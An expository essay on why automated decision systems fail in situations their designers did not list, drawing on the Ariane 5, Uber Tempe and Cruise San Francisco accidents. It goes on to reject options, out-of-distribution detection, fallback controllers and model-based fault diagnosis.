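The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, with nobody aboard, and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. An inertial reference unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the data to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. For safety, the rocket carried two identical units, one active and one on standby.

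Each unit also ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the routine to Ariane 4, where it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that a launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

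The routine calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of the sequence, the number exceeded that limit, and the unit's software raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction.

The specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting a failure, saving a record of it and shutting down the processor. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the spare unit can take over. But the spare was running the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The two failures had a shared cause, like the flood that disables both pumps in a fault tree.

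The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer calculated a correction for a change of attitude that had not occurred and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket as intended.

Two failures occurred here in quick succession. The first was a missing state, because the specification covered a broken unit but not a working unit with a number too large for its format. The second was misrecognition, because the main computer interpreted a fault message as a measurement.

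The engineers had identified seven variables that could produce an oversized number. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that the remaining three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal velocity, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no history

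On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the sensors were working and that the program tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

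The program classed every object it detected as a vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Over those few seconds, the program classed Herzberg as a vehicle, as "other" and as a cyclist.

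Whenever the program changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian is 6.0 metres from the car's path, then 5.3 metres half a second later, then 4.6 metres after another half second. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in a little over three seconds. The last figure alone doesn't show whether she is approaching, leaving or standing still, so the program has to base its prediction on her class. If she is classed as "vehicle", the program predicts that she will continue along her lane. If she is classed as "other", it predicts that she will stay where she is. Neither prediction has her crossing in front of the car. The program needed the earlier positions, just as the thermostat needed information about whether its boiler was already running.

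The design also handled pedestrians poorly when they crossed away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the program gave them no explicit goal, but it could predict a crossing from their observed movement if it continually classed them as pedestrians. It might therefore have coped with someone crossing at the same spot without a bicycle. A statement from investigators quoted in Fortune (2019), that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", is thus a little too strong.

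When the program determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at the program's permitted maximum for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut its speed by about 19 mph, although real brakes need some of that time to reach full force.

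All three kinds of failure contributed. The program misrecognised a pedestrian as other things, and its designers had supplied no goal for a person crossing there. Its stored action for an unavoidable collision was wrong even when the program correctly identified one, because a slower impact does less harm. The operator was supposed to compensate for these failures, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

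### San Francisco, 2023: a side collision that was not one

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

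*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed, using two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its program predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the taxi's lane. By then, the taxi was tracking her only intermittently. It would have avoided her completely if it had braked at the moment she entered the lane. It sent its braking command about half a second later, and its front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph.

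A front wheel then ran over her. She was so close that the taxi's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The program relied on those sensors to locate the impact, and it identified a collision from the side. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the stored response depended partly on where the impact occurred. After some collisions the car would stay where it was, and after many others it would pull over out of the traffic.

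The taxi responded to this supposed side collision by trying to pull over. It stopped, then set off again a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Even after a side collision, the taxi would have had no need to pull over, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found that it had also failed to identify that it was in this lane, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

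The car stopped because of another wrong diagnosis. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made a front wheel spin. The program never identified a trapped person, but it did detect that the car could no longer move accurately. Its stored action for that state was to slow to a halt, which happened to suit the true state too. Without that diagnosis, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of the side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout.

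The main failure was misrecognition, since the designers had provided for staying put but the program selected the other response. The true state is still in some doubt. Cruise's recall filing describes the Nissan throwing the woman onto the ground in front of the taxi, and the company's description of the defect refers to a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman, citing remote staff who watched the video, says she was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before it ran over her. If he is right, the recall did not quite describe the state that had occurred, although the company said its updated software would have kept the taxi still.

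The commissioned reports should also be read with some caution. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The firm stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman accepts that this is narrowly true but argues that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to nearly all the trouble other people cause.

### Working parts and wrong descriptions

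| | State the program identified | Stored action | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | In flight | Keep spoilers and reversers locked | On the runway, with little weight on the left leg |
| Ariane 5 | Broken guidance unit | Shut the unit down | Working unit, number too large for its format |
| Tempe | Vehicle or cyclist in its lane, or a stationary object | Drive on | Woman walking across the road |
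| San Francisco | Side collision | Pull over | Woman under the car |

In every row, the action is reasonable for the state the program identified. Investigators found no broken component that would explain any of the four accidents. The A320 was serviceable apart from some worn tyres, the supplier of Ariane's guidance units had followed its specification, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi, which is true only in the sense that the program ran as written. Like the thermostat, the machines mostly followed their written rules, and the error was in how those rules described the state.

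In three of the four cases, the designers had also made one kind of error less likely by accepting more of the opposite kind. A looser test for "on the ground" would have released the A320's spoilers sooner in Warsaw, but it would also have made them more likely to deploy in the air. Uber's engineers accepted late braking to avoid needless braking. A Cruise taxi that stayed put after every bump would block the street, and the company's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency crews. With such trade-offs, correcting the description for one state can make it worse for another.

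In the Ariane accident, by contrast, shutting down a guidance unit in flight gained nothing if the other unit was about to shut down too. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude, and it recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimates. Continuing to send them would have saved the rocket even if no one had foreseen the oversized number.

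A similar default might have protected the woman in San Francisco. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again, because its program had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably just been hit. Such a rule could be written without foreseeing a Nissan or a person under the car, since it requires only that the program treat a pedestrian who has disappeared near a collision as a reason to stop. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over.

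### Were these just bugs?

A software engineer might object that these were ordinary bugs that better testing would have caught, and that we can learn nothing general about lists of states from them. The developers did repair several of them. Uber changed its program to keep an object's history when the object's class changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Cruise also wrote an update within a month.

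Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bug. If a bug is a departure from the specification, most of these faults were not bugs, and testing the program against its specification would not have found them. Safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a design that does what its developers specified but cannot handle the situation it is in. All of the faults were bugs in the broader sense of anything a developer would want to correct, but it does not follow from this that testing would have found them. After an accident, one can always describe a test that would have caught the fault, so it is fairer to ask whether the developers could have described that test beforehand, using what they already knew.

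Ariane 5 easily meets that standard, so the objection holds. Anticipating this state took no imagination, because the missing test was of the rocket's own planned flight. Engineers could have put a guidance unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory, and the Inquiry Board was sure that this would have exposed the fault. When investigators later ran the software with the real trajectory data, it failed in the same way. But the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, and in 1992 they decided to simulate the units in software for the full flight simulations instead of using real ones. The board thought their reasons were technically valid but that the decision carried a definite risk.

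This largely holds for Tempe as well. People crossing away from crosswalks are a familiar hazard, and the city had put up four signs on that stretch of the central reservation telling them not to. When investigators asked for a count, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in a day, although a concert nearby had probably raised the numbers. Still, a test with a pedestrian crossing the road might have missed the fault, because the program could have predicted her path if it had classed her correctly throughout. The testers also needed someone whom the program would keep reclassifying, such as a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. A reasonably varied set of trials would probably have included such a person. But the one-second delay in braking could not have come as a surprise in testing, because Uber had added it deliberately.

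The objection is weaker for Warsaw. The designers could have tested a fast landing on one leg and found a delay, but they had locked the systems on purpose. They would still have had to weigh the danger of a late release on the runway against that of an early release in the air. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this kind of weighing "judgment". Even after the accident, the Main Commission asked the manufacturer only to analyse the possibility of letting crews override the lock in an emergency.

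Poor testing is harder to blame for the Cruise accident than for the other three, at least if a test has to include the whole sequence of events. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Simulation is much faster, but someone has to write the scenario first. According to Koopman, staff discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman used phrases such as "insane hypothetical".

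That reaction makes sense for the exact sequence of events but not for its outcome. A pedestrian under a car after a collision is a foreseeable state, however she got there, and a tester could have started the simulation from that state. The state belongs on the list when it is described that coarsely, and the objection regains much of its force. But a coarse description can also leave out the detail that makes the program fail, as "pedestrian crossing the road" would have done in Tempe.

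So better testing would very probably have prevented two of these accidents and might have prevented the other two. This weakens the claim that the accidents were unavoidable results of an incomplete list. But it does not show that testing can complete the list, because in each case the testers would have had to choose the right state, or a description broad enough to include it, without an accident to guide them.

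The Inquiry Board proposed a remedy that relies less on choosing the right test. It wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device, in effect its validity range. Such a declaration for Ariane's guidance units would have given a maximum horizontal velocity, which an engineer could have compared with the new trajectory in advance. Writing one for the Cruise taxi would be much harder, because its instruments did not measure whether a person was under the car.

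## Whether a machine can tell that it is outside its range

A declared validity range protects a machine only if something checks it while the machine is running. For Ariane's guidance units, the check would have been a single comparison, because the limit applied to one number that the software was already calculating. Most programmed decision machines have no such number, and a search for the best match always finds one, however bad it is. To detect a new state, a machine needs a separate test of whether the best match is good enough.

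### A best match at any distance

In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing uncertainty choose the action that turned out best in similar past cases. This rule suits decisions where nobody can list the possible states. Pomerol and Adam repeat Gilboa and Schmeidler's example of a recruiter choosing a sales representative. A list of states would have to describe every present and future quality of every candidate, but the recruiter can still remember how earlier appointments worked out.

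Faced with a new problem *p*, the decision-maker gives each action *a* a score:

U_p(*a*) = Σ s(*p*, *q*) · u(*r*)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which somebody took action *a*. Here s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the new problem and the remembered problem *q*, and u is the value of the result *r*.

Suppose a subway control program has two past incidents on file. Holding the trains at stations had a result worth 10 in the first, and running them through without stopping had a result worth 10 in the second. The program scores each action by multiplying its past result by how similar that incident is to the current one. Now a tunnel floods for the first time. The flood has a similarity of 0.02 to the first incident and 0.01 to the second, so holding the trains scores 0.2, running them through scores 0.1, and the program holds the trains. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.4,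 the scores would have been 8 and 4, and the program would have made the same choice. Multiplying all the similarities by the same positive number never changes the ranking, so the ranking doesn't show whether either incident is relevant to the flood.

The theory does include a kind of threshold, which *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) calls the aspiration level. The decision-maker subtracts it from the value of every result, and tries something new only if every familiar action then scores below zero. But this tests for disappointing results rather than unfamiliar problems. If the aspiration level is 4, the two actions in the flood still score above zero, at 0.12 and 0.06, so the decision-maker tries nothing new.

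Another version of the rule rescales the similarities for each action to add up to 1, so that many barely relevant cases can't outweigh a close match by number alone. In the plain sum, a thousand cases with a similarity of 0.01 and a value of 1 score 10 together, while one nearly identical case with a similarity of 0.9 and a value of 10 scores 9. After rescaling, the scores are 1 and 10. But rescaling makes novelty even harder to see. Each action in the flood has only one case, so the similarities of 0.02 and 0.01 both become 1.

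Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, also found it implausible that an untried action should always score zero. Someone who once owned a house in a neighbourhood, for example, will use that experience to judge the house next door. Their rule therefore also counts the results of similar actions, so it can score actions that nobody has tried, but again it does not test whether any case is close enough.

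Designers can easily program the machine to withhold an answer unless the closest case has a similarity of at least, say, 0.5. But this safeguard depends on how they measure similarity. If the measure compares location, time and number of trains but omits water, the flood may score as very similar to an ordinary signal failure.

### When deferring is worth the cost

The standard threshold for a machine that estimates probabilities goes back to Chow (1957), who studied machines for reading printed characters. Chow gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejection here is a deferral, in which the machine passes the case to a person instead of answering.

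Suppose an error costs 1, a deferral costs 0.1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most probable class has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Deferring is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than 0.1, so the machine should defer when *p* is below 0.9. In general, if an error costs *e* and a deferral costs *d*, the machine should defer when

*p* < 1 − *d*/*e*

If a machine's top probability is 0.98 in 900 cases and 0.7 in another 100, and it answers them all, it makes about 18 errors in the easy group and 30 in the hard one. When each error counts as a loss of 1 and each deferral as 0.1, the total loss is about 48 if the machine answers everything and about 28 if it defers the hard group. The loss for a deferral has to include the person's mistakes as well as their time. With only two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so deferring never reduces the expected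 loss if a deferral counts for more than half as much as an error.

To decide whether to defer, the machine only needs to know whether the probability that its answer is right is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a deferral counts as 0.2 of an error, the threshold is 0.8, and the machine should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in the estimates do matter near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and deferrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images.

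A more serious difficulty is that, as Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, Chow assumed the designer knows all the classes beforehand. A classifier divides 100% of the probability among the classes it has. Suppose a picture would turn up once in 100 million photographs of cyclists and once in 9.9 billion photographs of cars. It is extremely improbable for either class, but 99 times as probable for a cyclist as for a car. If the two classes are equally common and there are no others, the classifier gives "cyclist" 99%, and Chow's rule accepts the answer.

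That 99% is the probability of a cyclist given that the object is either a cyclist or a car. If there is only a 30% chance that it is one of the two, the probability of a cyclist is 0.99 × 0.3, or about 30%, and the same rule would defer. Chow's rule is therefore sound, but the classifier gives it the wrong probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the machine cannot reliably choose between known answers, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples.

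In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a very common type of neural network often becomes more confident as inputs get further from its training data. Far enough out, the network's score for each class changes linearly as the input moves further away, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 88% confidence. Ten times as far out, the gap is about 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998%. The proof concerns inputs of unlimited size, but a camera's pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens with real pictures.

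### Three scores for strangeness

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A detector scores each input, usually by distance, confidence or density, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues examined all three kinds of score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) and found that each measures something other than novelty.

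Distance scores use features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture on the way to its answer. The detector measures how far these features lie from the average for the nearest class, in units of that class's usual spread. If a feature averages 10 for cats with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured success by the chance that a random picture of a dog would get a higher distance score than a random picture from a familiar class. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector achieved 0.537. The network had not learned any feature that separates cats from dogs, because telling cats from trucks doesn't require one.

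Confidence scores use a low top probability as a sign of novelty, but the probability can also be low because the program is unsure which of several known classes is right. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, all of them known classes, and the program will be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence scores separated familiar pictures that had several correct labels from pictures of unknown classes, the scores reached only about 0.6 on the same scale. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, received about as much confidence as familiar pictures.

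Density scores come from a model of how common each kind of input is in the training data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar curve has the same height at −2 and at 2, so these two inputs get the same density score. But the new curve is e^(2*x* − 2) times as high as the familiar one, which is about 7.4 times at 2 and 0.0025 times at −2, so an input at 2 is good evidence of the new source and an input at −2 is strong evidence against it. Even a perfect model of the familiar data is not enough to tell these cases apart, because the ratio also depends on the new data.

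### Missed novelties and false alarms

A stricter threshold catches more new inputs but also flags more familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the confidence methods missed over 60% of the new pictures.

Take a detector with roughly those error rates, so that it catches 40% of new inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is new, 100,000 inputs include 100 new ones:

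| | New | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 4,995 | 5,035 |
| No alarm | 60 | 94,905 | 94,965 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. A much better detector that caught 95 of the 100 new inputs, with the same rate of false alarms, would still have fewer than 2% real alarms. The percentage is low mainly because new inputs are rare, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few new inputs.

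Whether this makes the detector useless depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. If a bank spends £1 checking each alarm and loses £1,000 on each new fraud it misses, 5,035 checks cost it £5,035 and save it £40,000. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, and no passenger would accept braking that often.

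### Whether the question is wrong

One of several remedies developers have tried is to train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unusual pictures. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters, which are closer to porcupines, and computer mice, which are closer to keyboards.

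A third remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the networks disagree less as the training data grow, even though the world outside those data remains as varied as before. In one experiment, this type of detector got worse as the number of familiar examples grew. Detection improved with larger networks and broader training, but slowly. Even with the largest network tested, which was trained on pictures from across the internet, any detector using its features would have had an error of more than 5% on a difficult test.

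Li and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are misconceived and that adjusting them will not help. This seems a little too strong as practical advice. An indirect sign can still be useful, as fever is for detecting infection, and Li and colleagues accept that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well. Many of their sharpest results concern new inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. One of their language tests also shows the limits of counting missed novelties. The program had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. The detectors missed more than 95% of inputs from a second collection, but these posed the same kind of question with the same three possible answers. The program may well have answered many of them correctly, in which case no alarm was needed.

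For a programmed decision machine, it is more useful to ask whether the stored action is right for the present state than whether the state is new, because the stored action may happen to suit a new state, and a state that looks familiar can still be dangerous. Novelty detectors don't determine whether the action is right, but considering this question gives designers a better reason to choose one detection threshold over another.

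### What no detector can guarantee

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether better methods could ever solve the problem in general. It defines detection as "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no new ones, can get as close as one likes to the best detector available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration. The paper proves that detection is not learnable in several settings, including the most general one.

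A machine that sorts apples by weight illustrates two of the obstacles. Suppose it has a record of many apples, and some pears weigh the same as some apples. The best response to a 150-gram fruit then depends on how common pears are, which a record of apples doesn't show. Now suppose that apples and pears never weigh the same, and every recorded apple weighs between 100 and 200 grams. A 230-gram fruit could be an unusually large apple or a pear. The record is the same in either case, so the machine gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one.

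The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is more precise about when detection can work. If familiar and new inputs never overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect new ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible versions, so the result has little practical use for them. More usefully, the theory supports detection when new pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

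Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. The stricter kind of learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough for every situation. If the number may vary between situations, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it otherwise is not. This is an improvement, but an engineer with a million examples still may not be able to tell whether the current situation needs a billion.

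### Checking the conditions instead

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by listing the conditions under which the machine may operate and checking each one with an instrument. The car industry calls such a list an operational design domain. It might allow driving only on motorways, in daylight, below 100 km/h and without snow. A monitor compares the car's position with a map, reads the clock and the speed, and checks for snow. If any condition fails, the car has left its domain, whatever its classifier outputs.

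Such a monitor can work as what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, a filter that screens inputs before they reach the main program. Engineers can add one to an existing machine, and the reason for each rejection is clear. But because the filter is separate, it cannot learn from the main program's mistakes.

A monitor of this kind also covers only the conditions somebody thought to declare. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco were on city streets where their developers had chosen to run them, so a check of road, speed and weather would probably not have raised an alarm.

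Monitors can also check whether an action has its expected effect. A thermostat could raise an alarm if the boiler has run for two hours and the room has not warmed by one degree. This would catch the open window in January without a row for open windows, as well as a boiler with no gas. A similar check finally stopped the Cruise taxi. The weakness is that the machine has to act first and wait for the result. Wasting two hours of gas does little harm, but in San Francisco a woman was under the car during the check.

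Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) report in *Grand Challenges in Resilience* that an adversary can also defeat a novelty detector by altering an unfamiliar input until the detector accepts it. A monitor that uses independent instruments is harder to defeat this way, because the attacker would have to falsify those instruments' readings too.

### After the alarm

Bagchi and colleagues write that a program can simply reject the inputs it detects as unfamiliar. This is true of a program that sorts photographs, but a drone carrying medical supplies, one of their own examples, is still in the air after it rejects a camera image and has to do something next.

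Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits a lift standing at a floor, but some machines still need managing after they stop. A nuclear reactor produces roughly 6% of its full heat immediately after shutdown, so something has to keep cooling it. Holding, or keeping things as they are, suits a drone that can hover, but only until its battery runs low. Asking a person suits a bank, which can delay a payment for an hour while someone checks it.

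The machine can also fall back to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers understand better. Lui Sha described such a design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over while it can still recover it. For example, a car whose fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 50 metres. If fog cuts the view to 45 metres, a car at that speed could not stop in time for a stationary obstacle, so the monitor must already have slowed it to just under 19 m/s.

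All of these responses are stored actions, so designers have to choose them for states they haven't identified. Pomerol and Adam mention a cautious rule that needs no probabilities, which is to pick the action whose worst result is least bad. For the man wondering about his umbrella, the worst result of taking it is 0 and the worst result of leaving it is −2, so he takes it. This works because he can live with carrying an umbrella in any weather. A driverless car that cannot identify its surroundings may have no such option:

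| | Ordinary street | On a level crossing | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | Blocks traffic | A train may hit it | No further dragging |
| Move slowly forward | Little harm | Clears the crossing | Drags the person |

Each action is disastrous in one of the three states, so the car has to find out which state it is in. The alarm went off because the car could not tell. A map of level crossings would help with this pair. Designers can often make a default safer in this way, by removing states in which it fails, but only states they have thought of.

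An airliner in flight is a harder case because it has to keep moving to stay up. It can circle, but this uses fuel, and the final reserve that airlines must keep is typically enough for only 30 minutes. The flight-control computers on Airbus airliners fall back to simpler modes when they lose reliable data, and in the simplest mode they no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. The autopilot can also disconnect, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft without an explanation of its state.

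The nearest thing to a safe default is an automatic landing. Since 2020, some small aircraft have carried a Garmin system that can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated. This system is itself a long sequence of programmed decisions and depends on good data about position, height and speed, so designers could not rely on it as the default for an aircraft whose instruments give conflicting speeds.

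## Machines that work out a new situation instead of looking it up

In every example so far, from the thermostat switching on to the emergency landing, a designer chose the response in advance. A machine could also store a description of how things work and use it to infer what is happening when something unexpected happens. If it did this reliably, nobody would have to list every possible state, and the main argument for keeping a person in the loop would be much weaker.

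### Finding a fault that nobody listed

An engineer with a circuit diagram can often find the fault in a device she has never seen. In the 1980s several research groups wrote programs that do the same, using a method called model-based diagnosis. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) contrasts this method with diagnosis from experience, as in MYCIN, whose rules record what experts conclude from particular symptoms. A model-based program works from the design, readings from the device, and a description of how each part behaves when working properly, without any record of past faults.

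Three parts of a circuit in de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987) are enough to show the method:

| Part | Inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1 | 3 and 2 | 6 |
| Multiplier 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Adder 1 | The outputs of the two multipliers | 12 |

The program predicts 12, but the meter reads 10. The prediction depends on all three parts working, so at least one of them is broken. The three parts form a conflict set, which is a set of parts that cannot all be working given the readings.

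The three parts can be working or broken in eight combinations, and the reading rules out only the one in which all three work. Reiter narrows down the other seven with a principle of parsimony. A diagnosis is a set of supposedly broken parts that is consistent with the readings, but would not be if any part were removed from it. This circuit has three diagnoses, each with one broken part. The adder may be turning 6 and 6 into 10, or either multiplier may be producing 4. The engineer can then measure the output of multiplier 1. If it is 4, that multiplier is broken. If it is 6, the fault lies in multiplier 2 or the adder.

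The full circuit also has a multiplier 3, which should produce 6, and an adder 2, which adds the outputs of multipliers 2 and 3. Adder 2 reads 12, as it should, and this correct reading also helps with the diagnosis. If both adders and multipliers 1 and 3 are working, multiplier 2 must be producing 4, because adder 1 reads 10. Adder 2 should then read 4 + 6, or 10. It reads 12, so at least one of those four parts must be faulty, and the four form another conflict set.

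A diagnosis has to include at least one part from every conflict set. Multiplier 1 and adder 1 are in both sets, so either could be the only broken part. Multiplier 2 is in only one, so it can no longer be the only broken part. Multiplier 3 or adder 2 would also have to be broken, with an error that cancels multiplier 2's effect on the second reading. Two independent faults are much less likely than one, so the engineer should measure the output of multiplier 1 next to distinguish between the two most likely diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams's program uses this kind of calculation to choose its measurements.

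Reiter stated the general rule in logic. A set of parts Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* is a part not in Δ} is consistent

Here SD is the description of the device, OBS the readings, and AB(*c*) the statement that part *c* is abnormal. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include a part from every conflict set. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that his published procedure for finding them could miss some diagnoses, and they supplied a corrected version.

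The designers described only correct behaviour, and the program counts a part as broken if it does anything else, so they did not have to specify that a multiplier might give 4 for 3 × 2. A device with 30 parts has over a billion combinations of working and broken parts, as many as the control panel with 30 indicators had patterns, but its designers need to write only 30 descriptions and a wiring diagram. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, mention one program that used this method to diagnose a real system of about 2,000 components.

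### A wire that should not be there

The wiring diagram is also the method's weakest point, because a program uses it to decide which parts could have affected a reading. Davis (1983) gave an example in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* of a device that adds binary numbers. The device gave 36 instead of 40 for 21 + 19, and 4 instead of 20 for 1 + 19. For each wrong answer, the program looked for a single broken part that could have caused it. It found three suspects for the first error and two for the second, but no part was on both lists.

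The cause was a bridge, an accidental connection like the one a splash of solder makes between neighbouring pins. In this type of circuit, if either of two bridged wires carries a 0, both do. One of the wires carried the 4 in the first number (21 is 16 + 4 + 1). The other was supposed to carry a 1 when exactly one of the two numbers contained a 16. Both 21 and 19 contain a 16, so that wire carried a 0, which removed the 4 from 21, and the device added 17 and 19. In the other sum, the first number has no 4, so the 0 on its wire removed the 16 from 19, and the device gave 4 instead of 20.

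Every part of the device worked. The fault was in a connection that did not appear in the diagram of what each part does. It joined two points that were next to each other on the circuit board but far apart in the diagram.

Davis points out that if the model includes every way one part could affect another, through stray wires, heat or electrical interference, any part could be to blame and the program can't narrow anything down, but if the model leaves one of these routes out, the program can never diagnose the faults that use it. He therefore had the program start with the simplest model and move to a richer one only when the simple one led to a contradiction. When the two lists of suspects had nothing in common, the program considered bridges and used the board's layout to keep only those between neighbouring pins. That left two candidates, and two more sums identified the right one.

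The contradiction was a better warning than the novelty scores that classifiers use, because it arose from a failure to explain the readings. But it arose only because the program assumed a single broken part. A program that allows several could have taken one suspect from each list and reported both as broken. When a model describes only correct behaviour, such a program can account for almost any readings by declaring enough parts broken, so it nearly always returns an answer, much like a search for the best match. Hamscher and Davis suggest treating a diagnosis of several unrelated faults as a reason to look for a simpler explanation in a richer model.

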